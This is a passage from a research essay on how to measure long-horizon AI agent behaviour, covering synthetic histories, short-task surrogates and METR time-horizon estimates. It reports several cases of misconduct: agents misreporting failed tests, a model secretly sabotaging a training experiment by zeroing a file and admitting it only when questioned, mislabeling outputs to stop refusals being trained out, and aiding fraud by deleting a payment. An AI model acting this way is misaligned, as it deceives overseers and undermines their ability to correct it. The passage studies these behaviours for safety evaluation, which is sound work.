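A model may respond to inserted text without reporting it, and resisting the text doesn't prove that the model recognized it as an insertion. In roughly a quarter of the preference trials with inserted reasoning or a complete inserted turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without detecting the insertion. When the inserted reasoning concerned ethics or power-seeking, Opus resisted 87% of the time, up from 49%, but its detection fell almost to chance. It usually treated the text as a leading question or its own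 mistake.

When models judge whether they wrote a history, some of the cues they use have little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to remember the reasoning behind a successful software fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made. Some models claim successes as their own more readily than failures, so a model could deny writing a stuck coding agent's history simply because it contains a failure. The testing software had also added tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and these tags were visible to people only in the raw requests. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence, and removing them shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

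These models are no longer current, and newer ones may be harder to fool. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, usually detected that the tools were simulated in the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues.

### The objection from foreign histories

A synthetic history can mislead a researcher if it puts the tested model in a state the model would never reach by itself, or if the model behaves differently because it did not produce the history.

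The overall rate of a behavior is

sum over all histories *h* of P(*h*) × P(behavior | *h*),

where P(*h*) is the chance that the agent produces history *h*. Writing a history lets the researcher estimate the second factor for that history, but gives no information about the first. If 30% of continuations misbehave after a history that arises in one run in 1,000, that history adds only 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. An unlikely history can still matter at scale, however. If agents do a million runs a day, a state that arises once in 100,000 runs will occur ten times a day.

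There is also direct evidence that models process their own text differently from text they didn't write. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested five models on their own answers and one another's. Each model was more certain about the next token when reading its own text. Starting a model's answer on a topic it wouldn't have chosen also made it less certain about what followed. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behavior after inserted text differs from its natural behavior. But they measured uncertainty, and a change in uncertainty need not affect whether an agent tells the truth. They also used older open models and didn't test agents. An agent's history already mixes its own text with large amounts of tool output.

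The best way to build a synthetic history is to start from the model's own earlier runs and change as little as possible. This preserves the model's style and most of its decisions, although the change can still create a state the agent would be unlikely to reach on its own.

When new turns have to be written, matching the model's style helps. Wang and colleagues found that rewording inserted text with another model raised the odds of detection about fivefold for Opus 4.5 and 23-fold for Haiku 4.5, but had no clear effect for Gemini 3 Flash. When Opus 4.5 wrote the insertions itself, with five of its own answers as examples, its detection rates for the three kinds of insertion fell from 34% to 6%, 35% to 0% and 9% to 0%, while its resistance fell by less. Telling one model to imitate another is less promising, because several models in the conversation test found such imitations slightly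 more suspicious than ordinary replacements.

The researcher can also check whether the model would take the steps in the history. If the history contains a false progress note, for instance, the researcher can cut the history off just before the note and sample the agent's next action 100 times, which costs about $30 at turn 300. If none of the samples contains a false note, the agent probably writes one there less than 3% of the time.

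Researchers can test more directly how an agent is affected by text it didn't write by making a comparison with natural runs. They take a snapshot of a real run in which the agent is stuck, have another model reword the agent's messages, and continue both the original and the reworded version. If the results differ, the wording affects the agent's behavior. False reports are too rare for a small comparison, so researchers should measure a more common behavior, such as whether the agent reruns the test before its final report. If 90% of agents do so in one version and 60% in the other, about 30 independent continuations of each version would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power.

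The researcher should report the rate as conditional on the history, as in "In four of 60 continuations, the agent misreported a test that had failed at hour six." Reporting only that "the agent misreports 7% of the time" would leave out how often the situation arises.

### A failed test in the eight-hour coding run

In the coding example, the researcher can create the situation without inventing any messages. Of 25 earlier runs with saved snapshots, about 15 would contain no broken test. The researcher restores each of those at turn 300, introduces a fault that breaks a test, and lets the agent continue. The fault should be somewhere the agent hasn't looked, such as an installed library, because the agent could notice a change to code it wrote.

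Four continuations from each of the 15 snapshots cost $2,640 at $44 each. If the correlation between continuations from the same snapshot is 0.2, these 60 continuations give about as much information as 38 independent ones. Sixty continuations from four natural snapshots gave only as much as 16. But introduced faults may differ from those agents encounter naturally, and runs without a broken test may involve easier work. A few pilot runs would show whether agents fix the fault too quickly for the experiment to be useful.

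Starting at turn 380 is cheaper still. Only 20 turns remain, so each continuation costs about $9 and 60 cost about $550. The history must now include 80 turns of failed repairs, about 40,000 tokens of text. The tested model should write these turns from examples of its own work, and the researcher should run the commands for real. The following details must agree:

- The test output in the history and the result the agent gets if it reruns the test.
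- The code and its version history, which must include every edit the agent appears to have made.
- The number of tests each time the agent runs the full set.
- The dates on files and log entries, which should advance by about 72 seconds per turn and match the machine's clock.
- The agent's progress notes and any compaction summary.
- The names and formats of the tools, including any hidden fields in the raw requests.

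The history should end with a complete tool result, because Wang and colleagues found that only 23 of 75 model-provider combinations reliably continued a message that stopped mid-sentence. The history also shouldn't contain a false progress note unless the researcher wants to study its effect, because a run that gets stuck is far more likely to end in a false report when its history includes such a note.

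The control is a history in which the test passes. The two histories can be identical until the last attempted repair, which works only in the control. Both then show the agent struggling for equally long and contain the same amount of invented text.

In the control, a report that the test passed is true, so if the grader flags it as false, the grader has made a mistake. The control also shows whether the agent's report depends on the result. An agent that reports a pass equally often in both versions probably isn't using the test log. After each run, the researcher can ask a separate copy of the agent whether it wrote the history. If the copy denies writing it much more often when the test fails, the failure itself is making the history seem like someone else's work. Asking the same question about untouched runs shows how often the agent disowns its own work.

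If results from the same written history have a correlation of 0.2, sixty continuations of one history would give less information than five independent ones. Six continuations of each of ten histories would give as much as 30. The histories should differ in the repository, the failing test and the attempted repairs, because ten rewordings of one failure would probably still produce similar results.

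## Using shorter tasks in place of long ones

A researcher can also write a small task that reaches the same situation at once, without a long synthetic history. In the coding example, this could be a small repository with one failing test that the agent can't fix. A run of 20 turns would take 24 minutes and cost about $3. Because every run contains the failing test, detecting a fall in false reports from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 runs per arm. Those runs would cost about $5,600 in total, compared with $450,000 for full runs.

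Shorter tasks are a useful substitute only if an agent responds to a failure ten minutes in as it would to one six hours in. Whether it does depends on why long tasks go wrong.

### Why agents fail more on longer tasks

Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons:

- **More chances to err.** Each step is as easy as before, but more of them have to succeed.
- **Harder steps.** Long tasks tend to contain more ambiguous or specialized work.
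- **Accumulated history.** Earlier work makes later steps harder, for example because the agent has left a bug in the code or its context is full of old output.

A short task can include a hard step, and simple arithmetic can account for the number of steps, but neither can reproduce the damage left by hours of earlier work. That damage matters more when each step relies on the one before, as when an agent changes a database, then the API that reads it, then the app that calls the API. It matters less in a task like a hundred unrelated renames, which has more steps, because a mistake in one rename hardly affects the next.

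### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a measure of what short tasks leave out, which they call the horizon residual. It compares the product from the milestone method with the real success rate:

1. Divide the long task into stages before running anything, and give each stage a test of whether it is complete.
2. As in the milestone method, measure the pass rate *qᵢ* of each stage from a clean checkpoint, with the earlier stages done correctly, and multiply the rates. The product, *P*_expected = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*, is the product baseline.
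3. Run the whole task without interruption and measure the actual success rate, *P*_observed.
4. Calculate the residual, Γ = ln(*P*_expected / *P*_observed).

Suppose an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time from a clean start. The expected success rate for a full run is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the agent completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, so full runs succeed about a quarter as often as expected. A residual of zero would mean that the extra chances to fail explain the whole decline. A negative residual would mean that full runs succeed more often than expected, perhaps because the agent learns something from the first repair that helps with the others.

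If *rᵢ* is the pass rate at stage *i* among full runs that passed every earlier stage, the residual is also the sum of ln(*qᵢ*/*rᵢ*) over all stages. In the example, the four terms might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The largest shortfall is then at the third repair, though an edit the agent made during the first repair could have caused it.

With *mᵢ* attempts at each stage and *m*₀ full runs, the variance of the residual is approximately

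sum of (1 − *qᵢ*)/(*mᵢqᵢ*) + (1 − *P*_observed)/(*m*₀*P*_observed).

With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 full runs, the variance of the residual is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.53 to 2.29, so the shortfall could be anywhere from 1.7-fold to 9.8-fold. The full runs contribute nine tenths of the variance, so extra attempts at the separate repairs would barely narrow the interval.

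The formula works badly when any of the rates is close to zero, as with rare behavior. If a researcher compares the 2% rate of false reports with a prediction from short tasks, the ratio of the two is still uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction after 150 full runs, which cost $15,000.

The formula also assumes that all the attempts are independent. Using the same tasks for both rates makes them rise and fall together, so the formula overstates the variance, because errors that the rates share partly cancel in their ratio. Peng and colleagues write that this effect makes the formula understate the variance. The formula can still understate it if the attempts cover only a few tasks. Resampling whole tasks, as the paper recommends, accounts for both effects.

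The researcher should multiply the steps' pass rates within each task before averaging across tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that build on the agent's own code. The best model passed 56.8% of the steps. If every step had that pass rate, the model would complete about 1% of chains of eight steps, a typical length, but it completed 18.5% of the chains. The steps didn't start from clean checkpoints, so the gap isn't a residual, but it shows how far off a prediction from the overall average can be when success is concentrated in some of the tasks.

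Even a well-measured residual doesn't show what caused the gap. An agent started at a given stage is told what to do next, but in a full run it would have to work that out itself. It may also get more total time when the stages are run separately. Peng and colleagues mention a benchmark where none of the 71 runs that used compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may have caused the failures, or runs that were already going badly may have lasted long enough to trigger it. To find out, a researcher would have to change only the history, for instance by clearing it partway through, and see whether the gap shrinks.

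### Clean and inherited code

Several benchmarks compare an agent that starts from correct code with one that continues from its own earlier work. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 chains of about three related bugs each. Agents started each new bug either with the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs applied or with whatever code they had left. Across seven models and three ways of managing context, agents fixed an average of 58.9% of bugs when given the developers' fixes and 36.5% when continuing from their own code. The results for GPT-5.5 show that the later bugs were not harder in themselves.

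| Position in the chain | Fixed from clean code | Fixed from inherited code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First bug | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| Second bug | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| Third bug | 75.9% | 28.2% |

Both versions start the first bug from the same code, so the small difference in that row is noise. Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next barely changed the average (36.9%), so most of the harm came through the code. In one chain, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. It later made the right change for another bug and still failed the test, because that test relied on the missing edits. (As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can't always infer such requirements from the earlier report.)

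ChainSWE's figures also give an estimate of the horizon residual. In the clean version, agents attempted each bug separately, so the share of chains in which they fixed every bug estimates the product baseline. That share was 20.0%, and it was 17.0% when agents inherited their own code. The residual is therefore ln(20/17), or only 0.16, even though the success rate per bug fell by more than a third.

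The residual is small because a chain succeeds only if every fix in it is right. An agent that has fixed everything so far inherits good code and does about as well as it would from a clean start. Most of the damage comes after a mistake, in chains that have already failed. A small residual is therefore weak evidence of how an agent works after a mistake, which is when false reports occur.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They ran 1,996 later tasks twice, starting once from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes. On the first task of each sequence, where both versions started from the same code, it was 1.8 points higher in the agent version,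 so noise is unlikely to explain the 5.6-point drop.

In two thirds of cases, the inherited code already failed tests from an earlier task, and the disadvantage in those cases was 7.6 points. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage was 1.4 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. One agent failed a hidden test because it wrote a function that dropped the line endings from its input. It then copied the same logic into its next task and failed that task too, though it solved the task when it started from the developers' code.

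In Multi-step SWE, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Faulty code left by earlier steps can't account for all of that gap, because weak models and difficult tasks also produce consecutive failures. Zeng and colleagues plan to run the steps from clean code to separate the effect of faulty code from these other causes.

The earlier figures of about 80% on separate milestones and at most 38% in continuous work come from Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*. On the scikit-learn repository, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. These figures are not success rates, so multiplying them would not give a product baseline. For each milestone, the score combines recall (the share of required tests that the agent makes pass) with precision (roughly, the share of the tests it changes that it fixes rather than breaks):

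score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that makes eight of ten required tests pass and breaks two others scores 81%, even though it has not completed the milestone. In continuous work, no agent fully completed more than 13.4% of milestones. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate but also kept breaking old ones. One early mistake can make tests fail at dozens of later milestones, so the fall in the score overstates how much worse agents became at new work.

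### Errors in the agent's own answers

Mistakes can also harm later performance by staying in the conversation history. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, with a chosen share of them wrong, and checked whether the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. This let them vary the errors in the history without changing its length.

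The largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, even without a reasoning step, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect.

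Most current agents reason before they act, so this effect may be weak in them. But a coding agent can't ignore six hours of its own code the way a model can ignore an old total. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because they had no versions of those runs with the errors removed for comparison.

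### When a substitute measure is valid

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial would take too long. They may measure blood pressure or tumor size as a surrogate for survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome: P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

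The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. A strong correlation doesn't guarantee that. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often as those who took a placebo.

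A short task can mislead a safety researcher in the same way. Suppose the extra sentence about failing tests is part of the user's request and prevents 80% of false reports while it is in the context. A short run never needs compaction, so the sentence stays in the context. In full runs, suppose compaction removes the sentence before the final report in 70% of the runs where the agent is stuck. The table shows the rates of false reports among stuck runs for three invented models.

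| Model | Short task, without the sentence | Short task, with it | Full run, without the sentence | Full run, with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 0.4% | 2% | 1.5% |
| B | 5% | 1% | 5% | 3.8% |
| C | 10% | 2% | 10% | 7.6% |

Without the sentence, the short task gives exactly the right rate for every model, and it always ranks the models correctly. But it shows the sentence reducing the rate by 80%, when the real reduction is 24%. An intervention could even have opposite effects in short and long runs. An instruction to keep progress notes might make an agent more careful in a short run, but in a long run give it more chances to write a false note and later repeat it.

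Prentice's criteria don't transfer directly to agents. A trial can record both blood pressure and survival for the same patient, but no single agent run is both short and long, so the researcher can only compare averages. Medical statisticians also use a method that fits better. They check across many trials whether the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. For agents, this means trying several interventions on both the short task and the full one.

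### Short misalignment scenarios

Some short tests use written material to give the agent a long history. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) placed models in simulated workplaces where they could take a harmful action. In one scenario, the system prompt told Gemini 3.1 Pro that it had worked on a research project for two months. Messages in the workspace showed that it had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's capacity for introspection, and that the project lead had then restricted its posting permissions. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini secretly interfered with the experiment, for example by replacing a key file with zeros so that the training run would look normal but change nothing. In eight more, it interfered and told the team.

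The two months exist only as text, so the agent has no code of its own from that time, no accumulated mistakes and no compaction summaries. The scenario shows how a model reacts to reading about such a dispute, but not how often two months of real work would produce one. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini admitted what it had done only after the project lead questioned it directly, and an agent working unattended may have nobody to question it.

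The rates should be treated with caution because Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for failures and adjusted this scenario while testing mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in 20 runs each, but any one of them could still do so up to 14% of the time in this scenario. They might also have interfered more if the scenario had been worded differently. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

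Short scenarios are better at showing what causes a behavior. In another experiment, a model had to label whether a second model had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always "no", because the second model had refused on ethical grounds. Two versions of the prompt differed only in the stated consequence of the label. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases when told that a "no" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and in 3.3% when told that a "yes" would be. The token limit affected results even in this one-turn task. With a smaller limit, the 74.4% had been 50.0%, because some responses ended before the model gave a label.

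The same approach could test whether an agent's earlier actions affect its later ones. In a scenario about fraud, GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading notice, drafted a misleading explanation and then deleted a suspicious payment from a company file. It refused only when the user asked it to rewrite board minutes. Each request may have made GPT-5.5 more likely to accept the next, or it might have deleted the payment even if that had been the first request. Starting some runs at the deletion request, with the misleading notice already sent by someone else, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

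### Choosing and checking a short task

1. **List what the behavior depends on.** For the coding example, this might be a test that the agent has seen fail, an instruction from hours ago, and two hours of failed repairs. Agents in Multi-step SWE reported success without naming any problem in 52% of the steps they failed, but they typically stopped once their own tests or the public ones passed, while the grader used hidden tests. If the agent in the short task never sees the failure, the task will measure careless checking instead of false reporting.
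2. **Build the task and match the conditions.** Use the same model, scaffold, tools and wording as in the full run. The short task shouldn't point out the broken test if the agent would have to find it in the full run.
3. **Compare three starting points.** Run the agent on the small repository, on the real code from hour six with a fresh conversation, and on the real code with the full history. If results differ between the two repositories, the small one is a poor model of the real one. If they differ between the fresh and full conversations, the history matters. Rerunning the test before the final report is again a more practical measure than false reports.
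4. **Test interventions, as well as models.** Try several changes on both the short task and full runs, again using a common behavior. A short task with no predictive value would match the direction of five real effects by chance only 3% of the time. At least one of the five should depend on length, such as repeating the instructions after each compaction. A short task that never triggers compaction will miss that effect, which shows the researcher where not to use it.
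5. **Check the mechanism in full runs.** If the intervention is a sentence in the instructions, look at whether it is still in the context when the agent writes its final report. Every full run provides an answer, whether or not the agent misreports, so 20 or 30 runs would be enough to reveal the 70% loss in the example.
6. **Set the standard in advance.** Decide how closely the two sets of results must agree before seeing them, and try more than one reasonable version of the short task. If the versions disagree about whether an intervention helps, none of them can replace the full run.
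7. **Repeat the check for each new model.** Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors in Sinha and colleagues' task, so a short task that was valid for one model may not be valid for the next.

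## Extrapolating from task-horizon trends

A researcher who has results for tasks of several lengths can fit a curve to them and extend it to tasks that are too long to run. METR fits such a curve to estimate an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. Predictions beyond the measured lengths depend heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, one reasonable curve gives a 23% chance of completing a 64-hour task, and another gives 6%. Predicting misbehavior this way is even harder, because a time horizon measures only success.

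### How METR estimates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. Collect tasks of many lengths. The first set had 170, from spotting the shell script among four files, which takes a person 3 seconds, to speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, which takes 8 hours.
2. Time skilled people on each task and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If two people succeed in two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours. Where there are no usable times, METR relies on estimates.
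3. Run the agent on every task several times, and score each run as a pass or a fail.
4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of a pass from the length of the task.
5. Do the same for many models, and fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons against their release dates.

If *p* is the chance of passing a task of length *t*, the curve in step 4 is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *s* × log₂(*h*/*t*).

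The fit finds the values of *h* and *s* that best match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope, *s*, is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They trust this trend more than any one model's horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises every horizon but hardly affects the growth from one model to the next.

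The coding run in the example lasts eight hours of wall-clock time, so the researcher would have to find out how long a person needs for the same job before using the formula. For the job to count as one long task, its parts must also depend on one another. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. In a real multi-hour task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix can reveal a problem that makes sense only in light of what came before.

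### Longer tasks and future models

Extending the curve in step 4 predicts how one model will do on longer tasks, while extending the line in step 5 predicts the horizons of models that don't exist yet. The two are easy to confuse because both give predictions about long tasks.

Suppose the best agent has a 16-hour horizon, and horizons double every 3.6 months. In a little over seven months, the best new agent should complete half of all 64-hour tasks. The trend over release dates doesn't predict how often the current agent completes them. To predict how an agent will do in a long run next week, a researcher needs that agent's curve of success rate against task length.

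Forecasts based on the trend over release dates can also go wrong quickly. At the start of 2026, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, the longest measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the researcher's own forecasts looked much too conservative. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. On the old trend, going from five hours to 12 should have taken more than seven months, but METR published the two measurements two months apart. Noise may explain part of the jump, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours.

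### Two curves through the same point

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its success rate has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 64-hour tasks. The table compares these success rates with those from a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling.

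| Task length | Logistic curve | Constant half-life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 92% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 84% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 256 hours | 8% | 0.002% |

The curves are close together on short tasks, which are cheap to run, and far apart on long ones. With one run per task, a researcher would need about 250 four-hour tasks to tell the curves apart with 80% power, but fewer than 40 tasks of 64 hours. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks of all lengths, and none was longer than 30 hours.

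The available evidence favors a curve that falls more slowly than the half-life model. An agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of its 50% horizon on the half-life curve and a fifth on the logistic curve in the table. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though they estimated both horizons from logistic fits.

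A Weibull curve, which statisticians use for survival times, gives a more direct comparison. It adds one parameter, *k*, to the half-life model:

*p* = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*).

A Weibull curve with shape parameter *k* = 1 is the half-life model, and with *k* below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. In a March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR fitted a Weibull curve to its data and found that it predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the usual logistic curve. The horizons in that note imply that *k* is about 0.5 for Opus 4.6, or about 0.65 after a rough correction for errors in the human times. On a task four times as long as its horizon, the agent would succeed 25% of the time if *k* is 0.5 and 18% if *k* is 0.65, compared with 6% under the half-life model.

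An agent's failure rate can seem to fall over time even if it never falls on any particular task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours for the agent, and the other half have a half-life of 64 hours. The agent completes 45% of 16-hour tasks and 25% of 64-hour tasks, because nearly all its successes at both lengths are on the easier kind of task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a sign of such differences in METR's data. When an agent attempted a task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if only the length of the task mattered.

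The half-life model may still describe an agent's work on one kind of task, but it is probably too pessimistic about a varied set of long tasks. A researcher with a single repository can't assume that the average curve applies to that repository.

### METR's measurements in 2026

METR changed its task suite twice in 2026, and the estimated trend changed as a result. In January, METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, so growth since 2023 appeared faster than it had with the old suite.

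By May the new suite was also too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent passes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the current figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on November 20. On a new set of tasks, TH2, the task horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow in a year under each estimate.

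| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Small differences in doubling time matter because they compound. If an agent has a 16-hour horizon, its successor a year later would have a 54-hour horizon under the first estimate and a 160-hour horizon under the last.

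The November update also found weaker results on costlier tasks and on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, gives two examples. METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can check most of the tasks behind the trend, so the trend may not hold for work that a person has to judge. For example, a horizon based on coding may not predict whether an agent will notice that its own evidence is weak.

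### What changes the horizon

Modelling choices had little effect on horizon estimates while models were in the middle of METR's range of tasks, but they matter more for models near the top. In its March note, METR tried about a dozen alternatives to the standard fit. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

In one test in the note, METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which raises the horizon, and the data have no tasks longer than 30 hours to offset this. A few mistakes on one-minute tasks can therefore change a prediction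 about tasks that take days.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. Excluding the small share of tasks that are public gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 7 hours instead of 12, mostly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, so the drop probably shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks it rates as longest, which makes the best models' horizons too long. Correcting for this lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by roughly 25 to 40% with the logistic curve. METR calculated the correction by adding more noise to the times, measuring the effect and extrapolating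 back to zero noise.

Even exact measurements of how long people take on a task would depend on who did the work. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. A researcher estimating the length of the coding run should therefore ask how long the work would take a capable newcomer to the repository.

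### Why the doubling time is steadier

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how uncertainty in human completion times affects the horizons and their rate of growth. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the completion times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

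If the human time for every task is too long by the same factor *c*, every horizon is also too long by *c*. On a logarithmic scale, this adds log *c* to every point, so the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning stronger people to harder tasks, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. Stronger people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the estimate. An error in the other direction could be just as serious. If horizons appear to grow eightfold in a year but the latest estimates are twice the true values, the true growth is fourfold, and the doubling time is six months instead of four.

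ErnestScribbler's check also uses the same tasks throughout. METR's new task suite in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 21%, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did. The estimate is therefore fairly robust to changes in the analysis, but less so to changes in the tasks.

An error in the horizon is a modest problem for predicting the date of a capability, but a much more serious one for predicting how today's agent will do on a 64-hour task. If the true horizon is 7 hours instead of 16, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that moves the predicted date by 4.3 months. On the logistic curve above, it lowers the predicted success rate on the 64-hour task from 23% to 13%.

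### Whether twice as long is twice as hard

In METR's formula, each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this straight-line relationship by replacing it with a spline, a curve whose shape is fitted to the data. They used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it.

Task difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves scored better on average than the standard one on all 12 measures of how well they predicted held-out tasks. Most of the improvement was for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three curves were nearly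 the same.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the relationship between length and difficulty could bend again for longer tasks. If tasks between 16 and 64 hours were about equally difficult, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete almost half of the 64-hour ones. If difficulty rose more steeply than before, even the 6% predicted by the half-life model could be too high. Results from shorter tasks wouldn't show which is true.

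### Benchmarks and everyday work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark-based task horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real jobs. He compares METR-style estimates, which he derives from models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks, with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, the benchmark estimate for the best model was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes.

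A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but an 80% horizon is an unreliable measure of it. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request is unclear or a file is missing. Even a perfect agent would then succeed only 85% of the time. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would fall from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes, with no change in its ability on the possible tasks. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. They may well explain part of the gap, since the success rate of OpenAI's agents declines slowly, from 80% at 12 minutes to a reported 46% on research tasks that take two to four hours.

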